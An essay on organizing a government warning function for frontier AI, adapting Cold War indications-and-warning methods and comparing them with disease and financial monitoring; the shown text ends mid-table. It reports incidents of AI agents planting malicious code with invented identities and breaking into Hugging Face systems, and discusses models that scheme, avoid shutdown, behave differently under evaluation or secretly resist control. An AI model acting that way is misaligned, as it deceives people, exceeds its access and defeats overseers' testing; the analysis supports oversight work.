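# Organizing a government warning function for frontier AI

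## What a warning function does

A warning function is the people, routines and authority a government uses to notice a coming danger and tell those who can act on it. Intelligence services have had one since the early Cold War, mostly to warn of surprise attack. Since 2024, several authors have proposed one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building them. It is meant to address a common problem in which signs of danger turn up in different places, the people who hold them do not share them, and nobody has the job of working out what they mean together.

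The months before the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a well-documented case. In July 2001 an FBI report described possible terrorist interest in flight training in Arizona. In August the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The head of the CIA knew about Moussaoui weeks before the FBI's assistant director for counterterrorism did, and the FBI's acting director heard only on the day of the attacks. More than a year earlier, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, could have found the full name of one of the future hijackers in its own database, but it waited for another agency to ask. *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's official report, compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests while no attending physician makes them work as a team. In its recommendations,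 the Commission added that nobody had been firmly in charge of any of these cases.

A panel of intelligence veterans reached a similar diagnosis in 1992. The DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992) was requested by the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), who then headed the US intelligence community, and draws on 47 expert witnesses. Its central judgement is that every major warning failure of the previous five decades came from an inability to combine and analyse diffuse information, rather than a simple lack of it. The panel also found that no one below the DCI was accountable for the warning system as a whole.

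The claim about past failures probably oversimplifies. It comes from insiders looking back, and hindsight makes the relevant signals easy to pick out. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the 9/11 Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more theory among tens of thousands of threat warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. With that many warnings, comparing notes does not help much unless somebody has decided beforehand which ones would matter.

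Warning staffs had worked on that problem since Pearl Harbor. From 1950 to 1975, an interagency Watch Committee in Washington looked for signs that the Soviet Union or its allies were preparing to attack. After the Cold War, Robert Gates, then Director of Central Intelligence, ordered a reform along the lines of the 1992 study, but the 9/11 Commission heard that it languished under later directors. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center took over responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks. The commission found no evidence that anyone there regularly applied the old methods, except in studying chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It concluded that nobody had really tried the methods before the 2001 attacks, so the attacks did not show that they had failed.

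### The basic terms

"Warning" can mean an activity or a message. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) defines the activity as identifying, characterizing, monitoring and persuasively communicating threats in time for a response. The message is an explicit communication meant to convince a decision-maker that the danger has changed.

Suppose a government fears that its neighbour may invade. Its analysts list what the neighbour would do first, such as move troops to the border, bring fuel forward and set up field hospitals. Each item on the list is an indicator. A satellite photograph of hospital tents near the border is an indication, meaning evidence that an indicator has occurred. A permanently staffed watch office checks incoming reports against the list. A named official, the warning officer, has to say when troops, fuel and hospitals together no longer look like an exercise, and has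 to argue with colleagues who would rather wait. The prime minister receives a warning product, which might be a bulletin, an assessment, an alert or a change of level on a published scale. It is strategic warning if it comes while there is still time to negotiate or reinforce the border, and tactical warning if it reports that tanks are already crossing.

Specialists define "indicator" in slightly different ways. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a declassified account of the Cold War system, reserves the word for a major action that the Soviets must take before they are ready for war. Grabo (2002), in *Anticipating Surprise*, a textbook she wrote for American analysts in the early 1970s, includes steps that an adversary merely "should or may" take. The difference matters when analysts don't see a step, because its absence is good evidence that no attack is coming if the step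 is unavoidable and easy to see, but means very little if the step is optional. Grabo's looser definition seems closer to experience. She reports that even a large crisis may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a full list, and that intelligence collectors can expect to see a smaller fraction still. She also denies that ticking off items has ever produced a warning by itself.

The list is still useful because it sets out what an observation would mean before anyone has a stake in explaining it away. The Counterterrorist Center had no indicators for the use of aircraft as weapons, though the 9/11 Commission thought training to fly large jets would have been an obvious one. So when the CIA's leaders learned of the Moussaoui arrest in late August 2001, under the heading "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", the news had no effect on warning. The Institute for Security and Technology's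 *AI Loss of Control Risk* likewise separates behaviour that would suggest people are losing control of an AI system from documented cases of lost control.

Definitions of strategic warning differ on how far ahead it looks. Some put it at six months to two years before the event. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning* (1992), the memorandum in which Gates ordered the reform, limits national warning to developments no more than six months away. Proctor would drop fixed periods altogether, partly because offices use them to claim territory or to avoid inconvenient work. His better argument is that responses take different amounts of time. Warning of a military attack may play out over months, but an emerging technology can call for decisions on research and budgets years in advance. On this view, lead time, the time between a warning and the event, should be judged against the time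 the response needs. A six-month limit would rule out any warning meant to prompt a new law or a new laboratory, so for AI it is more useful to define strategic warning as notice early enough to change policy or prepare.

### Warning, forecasting and incident response

Every warning contains a forecast, which is an estimate of how likely something is, and Grabo insists that policymakers will never get certainty instead. A forecast is complete once someone has made it, but in Grabo's view a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows he has been warned. The Director of Central Intelligence made the same distinction in 1992, separating the job of sounding an alarm that may call for action from that of improving a reader's understanding of an issue.

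A government can receive an accurate forecast and still not be warned. In July 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' formal joint judgement, predicted terrorist attacks inside the United States and named Wall Street, the White House and civil aviation among the vulnerable targets. The 9/11 Commission considered it an excellent summary of the emerging danger. The 1997 update devoted three sentences to Osama bin Laden, and the agencies produced no further national estimate on terrorism before the September 11 attacks. Officials continued to disagree about whether al-Qaeda was a nuisance or a grave threat, and nobody made them debate the question openly.

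The duty to persuade has a drawback, because an office that exists to raise alarms has some reason to raise too many. In his memorandum, Gates asked for a vetting procedure that would limit false alarms and also keep agencies from dismissing warnings, though each aim makes the other harder to achieve.

Grabo goes further and counts a warning as a failure if nobody acts on it. In her example, Korea in 1950, American forces detected Chinese troops in late October, and on 15 November the interagency committee in Washington issued a judgement that she considers a substantial warning, though it could have been clearer and more forceful. No one ordered a halt to the advance toward the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive began on 26 November. It seems harsh to blame a warning staff for a general's decision, and elsewhere Grabo more fairly describes a combined failure of intelligence and command.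 Still, her standard is useful because it makes the warning office care whether anyone has read and believed its work.

Incident response begins later, once people have identified an event. A response team contains the event, repairs the damage and restores normal operation. In the border example, this is the defence of the country after the tanks have crossed. The two jobs help each other. For example, a response team that investigates a small incident may find an indication of a larger one.

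### Six features of a warning unit

Not everyone agrees that warning needs its own staff. The CIA's analytic directorate long held that "every analyst is a warning analyst", according to the editor's note to Davis (2003). This makes sense in that a country specialist is well placed to notice changes there. But Grabo points out that analysts who write the daily reports drop whatever is old, tenuous or contradictory, and that in a crisis they are overwhelmed with new material just when a fragment from two months ago becomes important. In 1962, one group of American analysts followed the Soviet Union and Berlin while another followed Latin America. The two groups worked largely apart almost until the missiles were discovered in Cuba, and they mostly failed to see that odd Soviet behaviour over Berlin might be connected to Cuba.

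Grabo spent most of her career in dedicated warning staffs, so she is not neutral about them. But the DCI Task Force reached a compatible view by different reasoning. It found that warning analysts reason much as other analysts do, but spot more threats because they look for them deliberately. It recommended small dedicated groups working alongside the ordinary ones.

Patton describes one such group, the National Indications Center, which served the Watch Committee. It had a staff of 25 and an intelligence officer on duty around the clock. From Friday to Monday noon, the Center and each agency screened incoming information. On Monday afternoon the staff sent out a draft agenda, and on Tuesday each agency held its own preparatory meeting. The Committee met for two or three hours on Wednesday morning and drafted its conclusions during the meeting. Desk analysts checked the supporting text on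 Thursday, and the printed report went out on Friday. Patton admits that the routine was ponderous, but it taught people from rival agencies to settle disagreements quickly. In an emergency, the Committee could get a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called to meet.

Six features of this arrangement, and of the reforms that followed it, distinguish a warning unit from a body that merely studies danger:

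1. A mandate to warn. An order or a law makes warning the unit's own duty, so that it is nobody's by-product.
2. Continuous watch. Someone is following the incoming information at all times, including the quiet months.
3. Indicators set in advance. The unit has written down what it is looking for, and which danger each item would point to.
4. Access to non-public information. The Center had direct links to the major agencies, which passed it both routine traffic and items they had picked out as possible indications.
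5. Regular products. Reports come out on a schedule even when there is little to report. Grabo saw the dull ones as a kind of insurance that somebody had looked at all the signs.
6. A direct line to someone who can decide. Gates wanted warning reports to reach the heads of the agencies within an hour or two of completion, and required the agencies to reply in writing.

This list is based on practitioners' experience and post-mortems, not controlled tests, and the features don't guarantee success. The Center was operating when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968. American agencies had plenty of reliable information about the build-up, but important pieces of it apparently never reached senior officials. The volume of information was one reason, though Grabo thinks errors of judgement probably mattered more.

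### Frontier AI in 2026

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build most frontier AI, and they have competitors in China. Warning about frontier AI systems is a separate subject from using AI to help warning analysts foresee coups and invasions, which *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) examines.

Events in the summer of 2026 made the question pressing. Jen Easterly, who led the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency from 2021 to 2025, described two of them that August in *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026). An AI agent from Anthropic tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, and used invented identities to trick a person into running it. Separately, a swarm of OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing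 AI models, and took more than 17,000 actions before the company contained them. OpenAI had the information to explain the intrusion but did not realise for several days that the agents were its own, which left Hugging Face without an explanation during that time.

Neither incident did serious harm. Easterly compares them to the ignored warning signs of 2001 and calls for a weekly council of officials and AI developers to assess such events together. The comparison is persuasive partly because everyone knows how 2001 ended, and two incidents in one summer may turn out to be unrelated accidents. Someone has to judge whether they are related, using evidence from both companies and whatever intelligence agencies know about developers abroad.

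## Does a method built for military mobilization fit AI?

Cold War analysts could judge whether scattered reports belonged together because they knew roughly how a country gets ready for war. Six conditions helped them. They had an identifiable adversary who might intend to attack. The adversary's preparations were slow, costly and visible, came in a roughly known order, and ended in an unmistakable event. The state ran the satellites, listening posts and agents that watched for these preparations. Analysts had also seen enough crises and exercises to know what normal activity looked like. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions, but which ones depends on the development a government is worried about.

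### An adversary with an intention

Writers on warning usually define a threat as capability plus intent. Proctor's *The Warning Renaissance* (2024) calls this the dominant view and quotes the scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon, who say that if military intelligence has any truism, this is it. Grabo argues that an extraordinary build-up of force is often the best evidence of intent, because states do not usually pay for one unless they expect to use it. In the spring of 1944, for example, the German High Command could tell from the size of the Allied force across the English Channel that the Allies planned to invade.

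Similar reasoning applies to a foreign government that moves chips, electricity and its best engineers into a secret AI project. Analysts would learn how badly the government wants the system. They might not learn what it wants the system for, which the government itself may decide only once it has one.

Companies are harder to read in this way. Several leading companies have said for years that they want to build machines that match or surpass people at most tasks, so a warning analyst learns nothing new from that aim. Harm may also come without anyone intending it. Miles Brundage writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security. A company that skips a safety test to release a product a month earlier is not preparing an attack, so it makes little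 sense to ask what it would do first to prepare one.

The method only partly fits loss of control, in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does outside its authorized bounds. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes indicators that include scheming, deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, which fit the method if analysts treat the AI system as the adversary. But the Institute also lists goal misgeneralization, which requires no hostile plan because the system is competently pursuing an aim it picked up by accident in training. The Institute also cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight, and a watch office looking for an enemy would probably miss that.

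One reply is to ignore intention and watch capability. The strategist Michael Handel, whom Proctor quotes, thought it always safer to plan around what an enemy can do than around what he means to do. This seems right for most AI dangers, though it relies heavily on measurements that have a poor record even for armies. Grabo thinks Chinese deployments to Manchuria before the offensive of November 1950 were probably at least double most estimates of the time. In the 1950s the United States made the opposite mistake and considerably overestimated Soviet missile forces.

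### Slow, costly and visible preparations

A government can easily make threats or move a few regiments, but calling up half a million reservists is expensive and disruptive, even as a bluff. Grabo therefore treats that sort of step as hard evidence of what a government cares about.

Data centers are the part of AI that most resembles military mobilization. A large one takes a year or more to build and can draw as much electricity as a city. The builder needs land, permits, a grid connection and tens of thousands of specialized chips, which come from very few factories. Companies with public shareholders have to report their capital spending every quarter, and outside groups already publish data on many of the sites. To keep a very large AI project secret, a government would have to hide its construction site, power supply and supply chain.

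It is much harder to tell what data centers are being used for. An analyst with a photograph of one cannot tell whether its chips are answering customers' questions, training a new model or designing malware, whereas a field hospital near a border has fewer innocent explanations. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche and has observable infrastructure, while civilian and military uses of AI are mixed together and often work in the same way.

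The pace of construction adds to the difficulty. In Grabo's account, real preparations for war stand out because they include activities that a country rarely if ever carries out in peacetime. AI companies are always building, so another site is not abnormal. She also reports that analysts dropped some very long-term preparations from their lists, such as the start of a program to build many submarines, because their connection with any particular war was doubtful. A new data center is more like the submarine program than a field hospital. It can still give a government valuable years to change its own priorities, but it is weak evidence that anything in particular is about to happen.

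Some of the biggest AI advances may not require a new building. The Institute for Security and Technology links OpenAI's dramatic progress from GPT-4 to its later "o-series" to training on chains of thought, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps. Satellite images would not reveal such a method, and researchers can carry it to another company in their heads or read about it in a paper.

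Counting chips can even mislead. Grabo believes that faith in superior technology led Americans to dismiss the possibility that China would send poorly equipped troops against US forces in Korea. An office that ranked countries by their chips could similarly underestimate a country with fewer of them, as many observers underestimated China before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

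Cold War analysts faced a similar problem with missiles, which sharply reduced the time between a decision to attack and the attack. Patton admitted that he and his colleagues had found no satisfactory indicators for them, but he hoped to write some once they had more experience with America's own missiles. A government could do the same with AI by studying how domestic laboratories behave in the months before an advance, and then looking for similar behaviour abroad. A company can also make a breakthrough while international relations are calm, so governments lack the reassurance that later analysts had about nuclear attack, which they thought unlikely unless relations deteriorated first.

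### A known order of steps

The early indicator lists put preparations in order. Patton describes four stages, from long-range work on military capabilities to actions that might immediately precede an attack. The stages were supposed to help analysts judge how close the danger was. *Combating Surprise*, an article published by the CIA, proposes a newer technique that similarly requires the analyst to work out a pathway of steps leading to a future event.

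AI development also follows a rough order, in which a developer obtains chips, trains a model, tests it and releases it. But outsiders can follow only the beginning and the end, and a model's abilities may keep growing after its release. In 2022, Kojima and colleagues at the University of Tokyo and Google added the words "Let's think step by step" to questions for an OpenAI model that was already on the market. Its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 18% to 79% without any retraining. The Institute for Security and Technology gives a more basic reason for late discoveries: models contain internal representations that their makers never intended and cannot easily detect.

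Armies are also more predictable than AI researchers. Grabo calls armies slaves, in large degree, to their doctrine. If a unit's mobilization plan calls for requisitioning trucks from a local enterprise, the unit will very probably do so, and analysts can watch the trucks. AI researchers are not trained in a common doctrine, and they gain an advantage over competitors by finding a step nobody else has thought of.

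This objection is weaker than it looks, because military preparations never followed a reliable order. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilized and moved to the border in early May, then waited more than three months. One regiment reportedly received its ammunition on 9 May and then had it taken away. In 1956, the Soviet Union made all its preparations to intervene in Hungary within a few days. According to Grabo, most lists eventually dropped the distinction between long-term and short-term preparations. They remained useful without it, though less so for estimating timing.

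The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to develop gradually. Its warning levels rise from behaviour seen only in research, to isolated incidents in real use, to widespread incidents. This is a reasonable guess, since developers normally test systems before releasing them. However, the Institute also documents models that change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Such a model might show no problems in the laboratory, and the first visible sign might come from a customer.

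### An event that everyone can recognize

An invasion happens on a known date, so analysts can look back from it and work out which signs mattered. Grabo considers a crisis that ended in war more instructive than one that subsided, because afterwards nobody doubts that the preparations were real.

People who worry about AI often have no such event in mind. The editors of the papers by Kreps and colleagues did not ask contributors for a common definition of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human tasks as well as people can. The contributors also do not share a definition of the race towards it, and several describe a competition to reach an AI weapon capability that they leave undefined. Experts can have a useful discussion without shared definitions, but a warning officer cannot give six months' notice of an event that has not been defined.

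Gradual change makes the problem worse. The Institute for Security and Technology describes two scenarios from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems that seek influence cause a sudden and unrecoverable breakdown. In the other, people slowly lose the ability to compete with AI systems, and there may be no single day when control passes to them.

A warning office can avoid some of these problems by watching for narrower events, such as the theft of a leading model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control, or a foreign government taking over its country's AI companies. Watching for these events doesn't require agreement about artificial general intelligence. Warning doctrine also doesn't limit the office to wars. Gentry and Gordon's definition of strategic warning, which Gilmour uses in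 an article on the subject, covers any potential or impending event of major significance to national interests.

Still, an office that lists only recognizable events will tend to neglect slow ones. Proctor explains that the US Defense Warning Network, which runs warning for the military, separates enduring problems from emerging ones. Enduring problems are well defined and usually tied to a military plan. Emerging problems are newly identified and deserve temporary attention. The traditional indicator list suits enduring problems, but most AI dangers are still emerging.

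### Sensors that belong to the state

Patton's colleagues planned separate lists of things to watch for, each suited to different observers. Staff at the American embassy in Moscow could report closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, either of which might confirm that civil defence preparations were under way. Another list was for travellers looking out of train windows. Other sources were technical, such as monitoring radar and radio broadcasts. In every case the government decided what to look for and controlled much of the means of observation.

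The most useful evidence about frontier AI is usually inside a company, in test results, training records and messages between engineers. Most of the leading companies are American, and US law sharply restricts what intelligence agencies may collect about American firms and citizens. In some ways, these agencies are freer to investigate a laboratory in Beijing than one in San Francisco. For governments such as Canada's or Japan's, most of the companies they need to understand are in an allied country that might object to spying.

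A government also has an advantage when the developers are at home. It can ask them what they have found, or pass a law that requires them to answer, whereas Western governments could do neither with the Soviet general staff.

Commercial interests distort the information that AI companies do release. Companies hide their methods from rivals and advertise their results to customers and investors, and they may also have reasons to play down an ability that would attract regulators. The Soviet Union was secretive and boastful too, but analysts could discount its propaganda, which cost little, and concentrate on troop movements, which cost a lot. A company's high test score is harder to interpret because it may be both an advertisement and the best evidence available.

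### Enough cases to know what is normal

Analysts built their lists from general logic, knowledge of an adversary's doctrine, and the adversary's behavior in recent crises. Grabo thinks theory can't replace a real case. Analysts learned so much about Soviet mobilization and supply from the preparations for the 1968 invasion that they revised their lists afterwards. But cases can go out of date because armies change. By the time she wrote, Chinese forces and procedures had changed too much for the Korean intervention to be an absolute guide.

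In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. Incidents that summer, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, have since provided some small cases. The Institute had also run two tabletop exercises with elements of loss of control, but these mainly showed how poorly participants understood the consequences. The Institute suggests learning from accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where complex systems behaved in ways that their operators could not correct in time. Those accidents would help with questions about human error, but they would help less with questions about the systems themselves, because AI systems, unlike airliners, can acquire new abilities between uses.

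Ordinary AI releases are common enough for a government to learn the usual rate of improvement. But that rate is fast, so an analyst who compares this year's models with those of two years ago will find alarming changes everywhere. Looking for results well above the recent trend makes more sense, but each new generation of models provides only a few results, and some of the surprises will be noise.

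### How far the cyber precedent goes

People who want to use the method for AI can point out that others have already extended it to cyberattacks, which don't require mobilizing troops. Proctor quotes Lowenthal, another intelligence scholar, who thinks cyberspace challenges many familiar ideas about early warning. In Lowenthal's view, intentions are no more hidden than before, but capabilities are basically no longer an issue, presumably because so many people have the tools that owning them proves very little.

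Several authors have tried to adapt the method to cyber threats anyway. An article in Small Wars Journal drew on Grabo's work to argue that analysts can treat cyber threats much like other concealed attacks. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA, 2018) published a framework in which an organization breaks an attack it expects into indicators it can monitor continuously. *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (Lilly, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) recommended such frameworks to NATO governments. *Using Intent-Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (Kolva, Ante and Folk, 2023) extended the idea to terrorist groups, which had lost ground in the physical world but were still present online.

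These are mostly proposals, and they are poor evidence that the method works in its new setting. Lilly and colleagues described general discontent among NATO agencies and governments that their approach to cyber incidents was still reactive, and found no generally accepted practice for warning. MeriTalk's *INSA Releases Framework for Better Cyber Threat Sharing* reports practical obstacles, including a shortage of people with both cyber and intelligence skills and an ineffective approach to contracts and procurement. INSA also found that many organizations concentrated too narrowly on known threats and techniques. An indicator list could easily make that worse, since it contains only what somebody has already thought of. Proctor found relatively little formal work on the possible shortfalls of indicators and scenarios in general.

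If an attacker's tools reveal little, cyber analysts can also study his motives, targets and quarrels, all of which a terrorist group may discuss online. With frontier AI, developers' stated intentions reveal little, so analysts have to measure what the systems can do. The cyber precedent is therefore encouraging for attacks that people carry out with AI, because there is still a human attacker to study. It offers much less support for warning about loss of control or sudden technical progress.

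Grabo makes a better case for carrying the method over. In January 2002, after the collapse of the Soviet Union and the attacks of September 11, she wrote that the analytic problems of warning had hardly changed. People still failed to take unlikely but very dangerous threats seriously, collectors and analysts didn't talk to each other, and majorities ignored minorities who were right. An AI warning office could have the same problems. Her remedies rely on good records and people willing to disagree with the majority, so they don't require a military adversary.

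One of these remedies is a chronology. The analyst lists every odd event under the date it happened, not the date it was reported, and includes his own side's actions. He doesn't have to prove first that the events are connected. In the Hugging Face case, a shared chronology would have put OpenAI's evaluation runs next to the intrusion.

### Disease outbreaks and financial crises

Public health agencies and central banks also try to anticipate threats, but these threats usually don't come from an enemy, and private parties hold much of the evidence. The methods these institutions use may suit parts of AI better than a military method does.

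In most countries, doctors and laboratories must by law report certain diseases. Health agencies define each disease beforehand, count the cases and compare the count with the number they expect. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, compares the share of medical visits for flu-like illness with a baseline from weeks with little flu. Agencies also keep categories for illnesses they cannot yet name. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China set up reporting for pneumonia of unknown cause, and the first known Covid-19 patients in Wuhan fitted that description.

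A similar system would work well for AI products that many people already use. A government could define certain incidents, such as an agent getting round a restriction, require companies to report them, and look for a rise in the number per million tasks. It would also need a category for unexplained incidents. The weak point is the baseline, because companies keep replacing their models and users keep giving them new kinds of work, whereas flu comes back every winter in a broadly similar form. A rise in reports could mean worse behaviour or just more honest reporting. Counting small incidents also doesn't help against a disaster that isn't preceded by any.

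Financial monitoring handles slow change better. The US Federal Reserve regularly reviews asset prices, borrowing by households and businesses, leverage in the financial sector, and dependence on short-term funding. It looks for vulnerabilities, which are conditions that could turn a shock from any source into a crisis. Since 2009 the Fed has also tested whether large banks would survive a severe recession. It can run these tests without predicting when the next recession will come.

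The AI equivalent would be to track how far hospitals, banks and AI companies rely on systems that nobody checks closely, and to test whether their staff could still switch those systems off. That would cover both passive loss of control and the corner-cutting that worries Brundage. The drawback is that a vulnerability can last for years without a crisis, and readers get used to hearing about it. The Bank of England had published a regular financial stability review since 1996, but the 2008 crisis still caught it largely unprepared.

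### Where the method fits

No single method covers all the developments that governments worry about. The match is roughly as follows:

| Development | Fit of the military method | Main reason | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A foreign government's crash AI program | Good | There is a rival to study, and construction and power use are visible | Evidence about what the systems can do |
| A build-up of chips and data centers | Good for size and timing, poor for purpose | The same building can serve many uses | Information from the operators |
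| An attack that a known group carries out with AI | Fair | The group's motives may show, though its tools are common | Methods from cyber warning |
| Misbehaviour by AI systems in use | Fair | Observers can define incidents in advance, but there may be no hostile plan | Case reporting, as for diseases |
| Growing dependence on AI, or declining safety standards | Poor | There is no clear final event | Monitoring of vulnerabilities, as in finance |
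| A sudden gain in ability from a new training method | Poor | There are few outward signs, and the developers may find out late | Repeated testing inside the companies |

The method needs care even where it fits AI best. Karl Mueller argues in the papers by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe about a rival's progress can matter as much as the truth, and a mistaken belief that the rival is close to a decisive weapon could lead a state to attack first. An office that describes every large Chinese data center as mobilization could help cause the conflict it exists to prevent. It can report with some confidence how big a project is and when the site will be ready, but it should be much more hesitant about what the project is for.

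A sudden gain in ability is the hardest case and may also be one of the most important. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the main danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals can do. If she is right, governments most need warning about the abilities that are hardest to see from outside. Watching buildings and budgets will not provide that warning, and a warning office should tell its government so in time to arrange access to the companies' own tests before a surprise.

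## Choosing scenarios and tying indicators to them

A warning office needs a short list of developments to watch, because one that tried to follow everything in AI would turn into a news service. The best way to write the list is to start from the decisions leaders might face and work backwards. For each development, the office asks what the government would do differently if it knew, and how long that would take. If the government would do nothing differently, the office can leave the subject to researchers.

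If AI lets unskilled criminals break into well-defended computer networks, the main response is for hospitals, banks and power companies to find and replace their old software. If that takes a year, a warning three months ahead comes too late for most of them. When the danger is theft of a leading model, a company's security team can disconnect a server in minutes, so even an hour's notice is very useful. The team probably already knows that foreign spies are interested, so a general warning about them adds little.

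Government routine uses up lead time as well. Suppose a sign first appears a year before the event. If companies report quarterly, the office may not hear of it for three months. If the committee that considers the office's reports also meets quarterly, another three months may pass, leaving six months to act. In Europe the delays can be much longer. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, observe that EU policy often takes years while the technology can shift in months. For example, the European Commission planned to set up an initiative on frontier AI in early 2026, but the large computing sites it would need were not due until 2027 or 2028. A European government that wants the option of training its own frontier model may therefore need about two years' notice, which few indicators will give.

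Exercises are a good way to find out which decisions matter. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a development in AI. A warning office could ask the players afterwards what they wish they had known six months earlier.

### The lists on offer

Mitre (2025) presented another list of dangers, from RAND, to a US Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, drawing on a paper written with Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", or shift the balance of power more gradually as armed forces adopt it. It might teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons, or become an independent actor that people cannot control. The race to build it might itself make the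 world unstable.

Mitre offered the five problems as a rubric for judging a defence strategy, so they come without indicators, observers or lead times. They are still useful to a watch office because they show that it would need to look in different places. To find a wonder weapon, it would look inside laboratories for something like a cyber capability that could stop an enemy from hitting back. To detect gradual shifts, it would need evidence about military exercises and purchasing, since Mitre cites research suggesting that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. Instability depends on what leaders believe about their rivals, which analysts would have to learn from speeches, diplomats and intercepted conversations. An office that only tested AI models would miss both the gradual shifts and the instability.

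The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) comes closer to an indicator list. It reports on a forum the Federation held at the US Capitol in September 2025 for about 80 people from government, industry and research. It proposes "signposts" for three abilities: automating much of research and development, working independently on long tasks, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. Participants also wanted governments to watch for more bioweapons activity as AI improves.

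These indicators are sensible, but they have no thresholds. An analyst asked whether AI has automated a "significant" portion of research cannot tell whether that means a third of it or nine tenths. Bioweapons activity is easier to recognise, and intelligence agencies already look for it, but by the time they find it, someone may have been getting help from AI for months. The forum's best contribution may be its doubts about a symmetrical race with China. Participants thought that the Chinese government cared more about spreading AI through existing industries than about reaching artificial general intelligence first. If they are right, an office that watched only for a Chinese breakthrough could miss China pulling ahead in the use of AI in factories and hospitals.

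Negele and colleagues want European governments to track four subjects: what frontier systems can do and where they are heading, how they affect society, what they mean for national security, and how a country compares with its rivals. They also ask whether certain events should trigger faster decisions in the EU, such as the arrival of models that can work independently on month-long tasks, widespread disruption of the labour market, or a credible demonstration that AI could be misused catastrophically. The month-long task is the most promising trigger because somebody can measure it in advance. Widespread job losses would be a poor warning because they are the harm governments wanted to prepare for.

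The most detailed set of government scenarios is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five versions of 2030. In Slow Burn, AI advances more slowly and causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly catch up with the best closed ones, and attackers generally gain more than defenders. Two scenarios share the same faster progress but differ in their economic effects: Augmented Growth has a boom with stable employment, while Transformation Economy has recession-level unemployment. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all mental work from 2029, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

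The Office asks departments how they would know which of these futures was approaching and what they would need to measure, but leaves them to work out the answer. It gives no likelihoods and warns that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios. This works for testing a policy but makes warning awkward, because no indicator can show which future is approaching if all of them might be partly true. In the original 2023 exercise, the Office cut 32 possible combinations to 13, and experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. A warning office would instead choose scenarios that call for different decisions.

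One solution is for an office to track the uncertainties within the scenarios separately. Each scenario combines six, including capability, access to models, and effects on jobs. For example, an office could track the gap between open and closed models, which the Government Office for Science puts at around 18 months in its Transformation Economy scenario and much less in Open Frontier. The gap is useful to measure because it is roughly how long defenders have to prepare between the day a company's closed model first shows a dangerous ability and the day anyone can download a model that has it.

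The Canadian government took a different approach. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports on a workshop that the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted in March 2025. It combines five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota choose five of these, mostly extreme ones because governments tend to neglect those. They treat a plateau in AI progress as almost interchangeable with continued fast progress, partly because people living through a plateau could not be confident that it would last. Similarly, if a warning office cannot tell two scenarios apart and both call for the same response, it should merge them. If they call for different responses, the office most needs evidence that would distinguish them.

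*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD, sets out another four scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* sets out five. The US Congress has ordered similar work at the Department of Defense. AGORA's summary of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), describes a committee that must assess where AI is heading and what adversaries are doing, meet every quarter, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. Governments therefore have plenty of scenarios but far fewer indicators for working out which one they are in.

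### A sample set for four scenarios

The table below shows an illustrative set of indicators tied to four scenarios: a breakthrough by a foreign rival, AI that does most of the work of developing better AI, attack tools that anyone can get, and theft of a leading model. The lead times are rough guesses at how far ahead of the full danger each sign might appear.

| Scenario and main decision | Indicator | Who could observe it | How early |
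|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign breakthrough:** whether to change national priorities for computing, alliances and diplomacy | One site receives far more chips and power than its known customers need | Intelligence agencies, satellite companies, chip suppliers | 1–2 years |
| | Leading researchers stop publishing and move to the same project | Academics in the field, intelligence agencies | 6–18 months |
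| | A new foreign model matches the best ones using much less computing | Government and independent testers | Weeks, or too late |
| **Automated AI research:** whether to require more testing, security and reporting before a company continues | A laboratory keeps its best model and most of its computing for internal research | Company staff, cloud providers | 3–12 months |
| | Models complete month-long research projects with little human help | The developer, government testers with access | 3–12 months |
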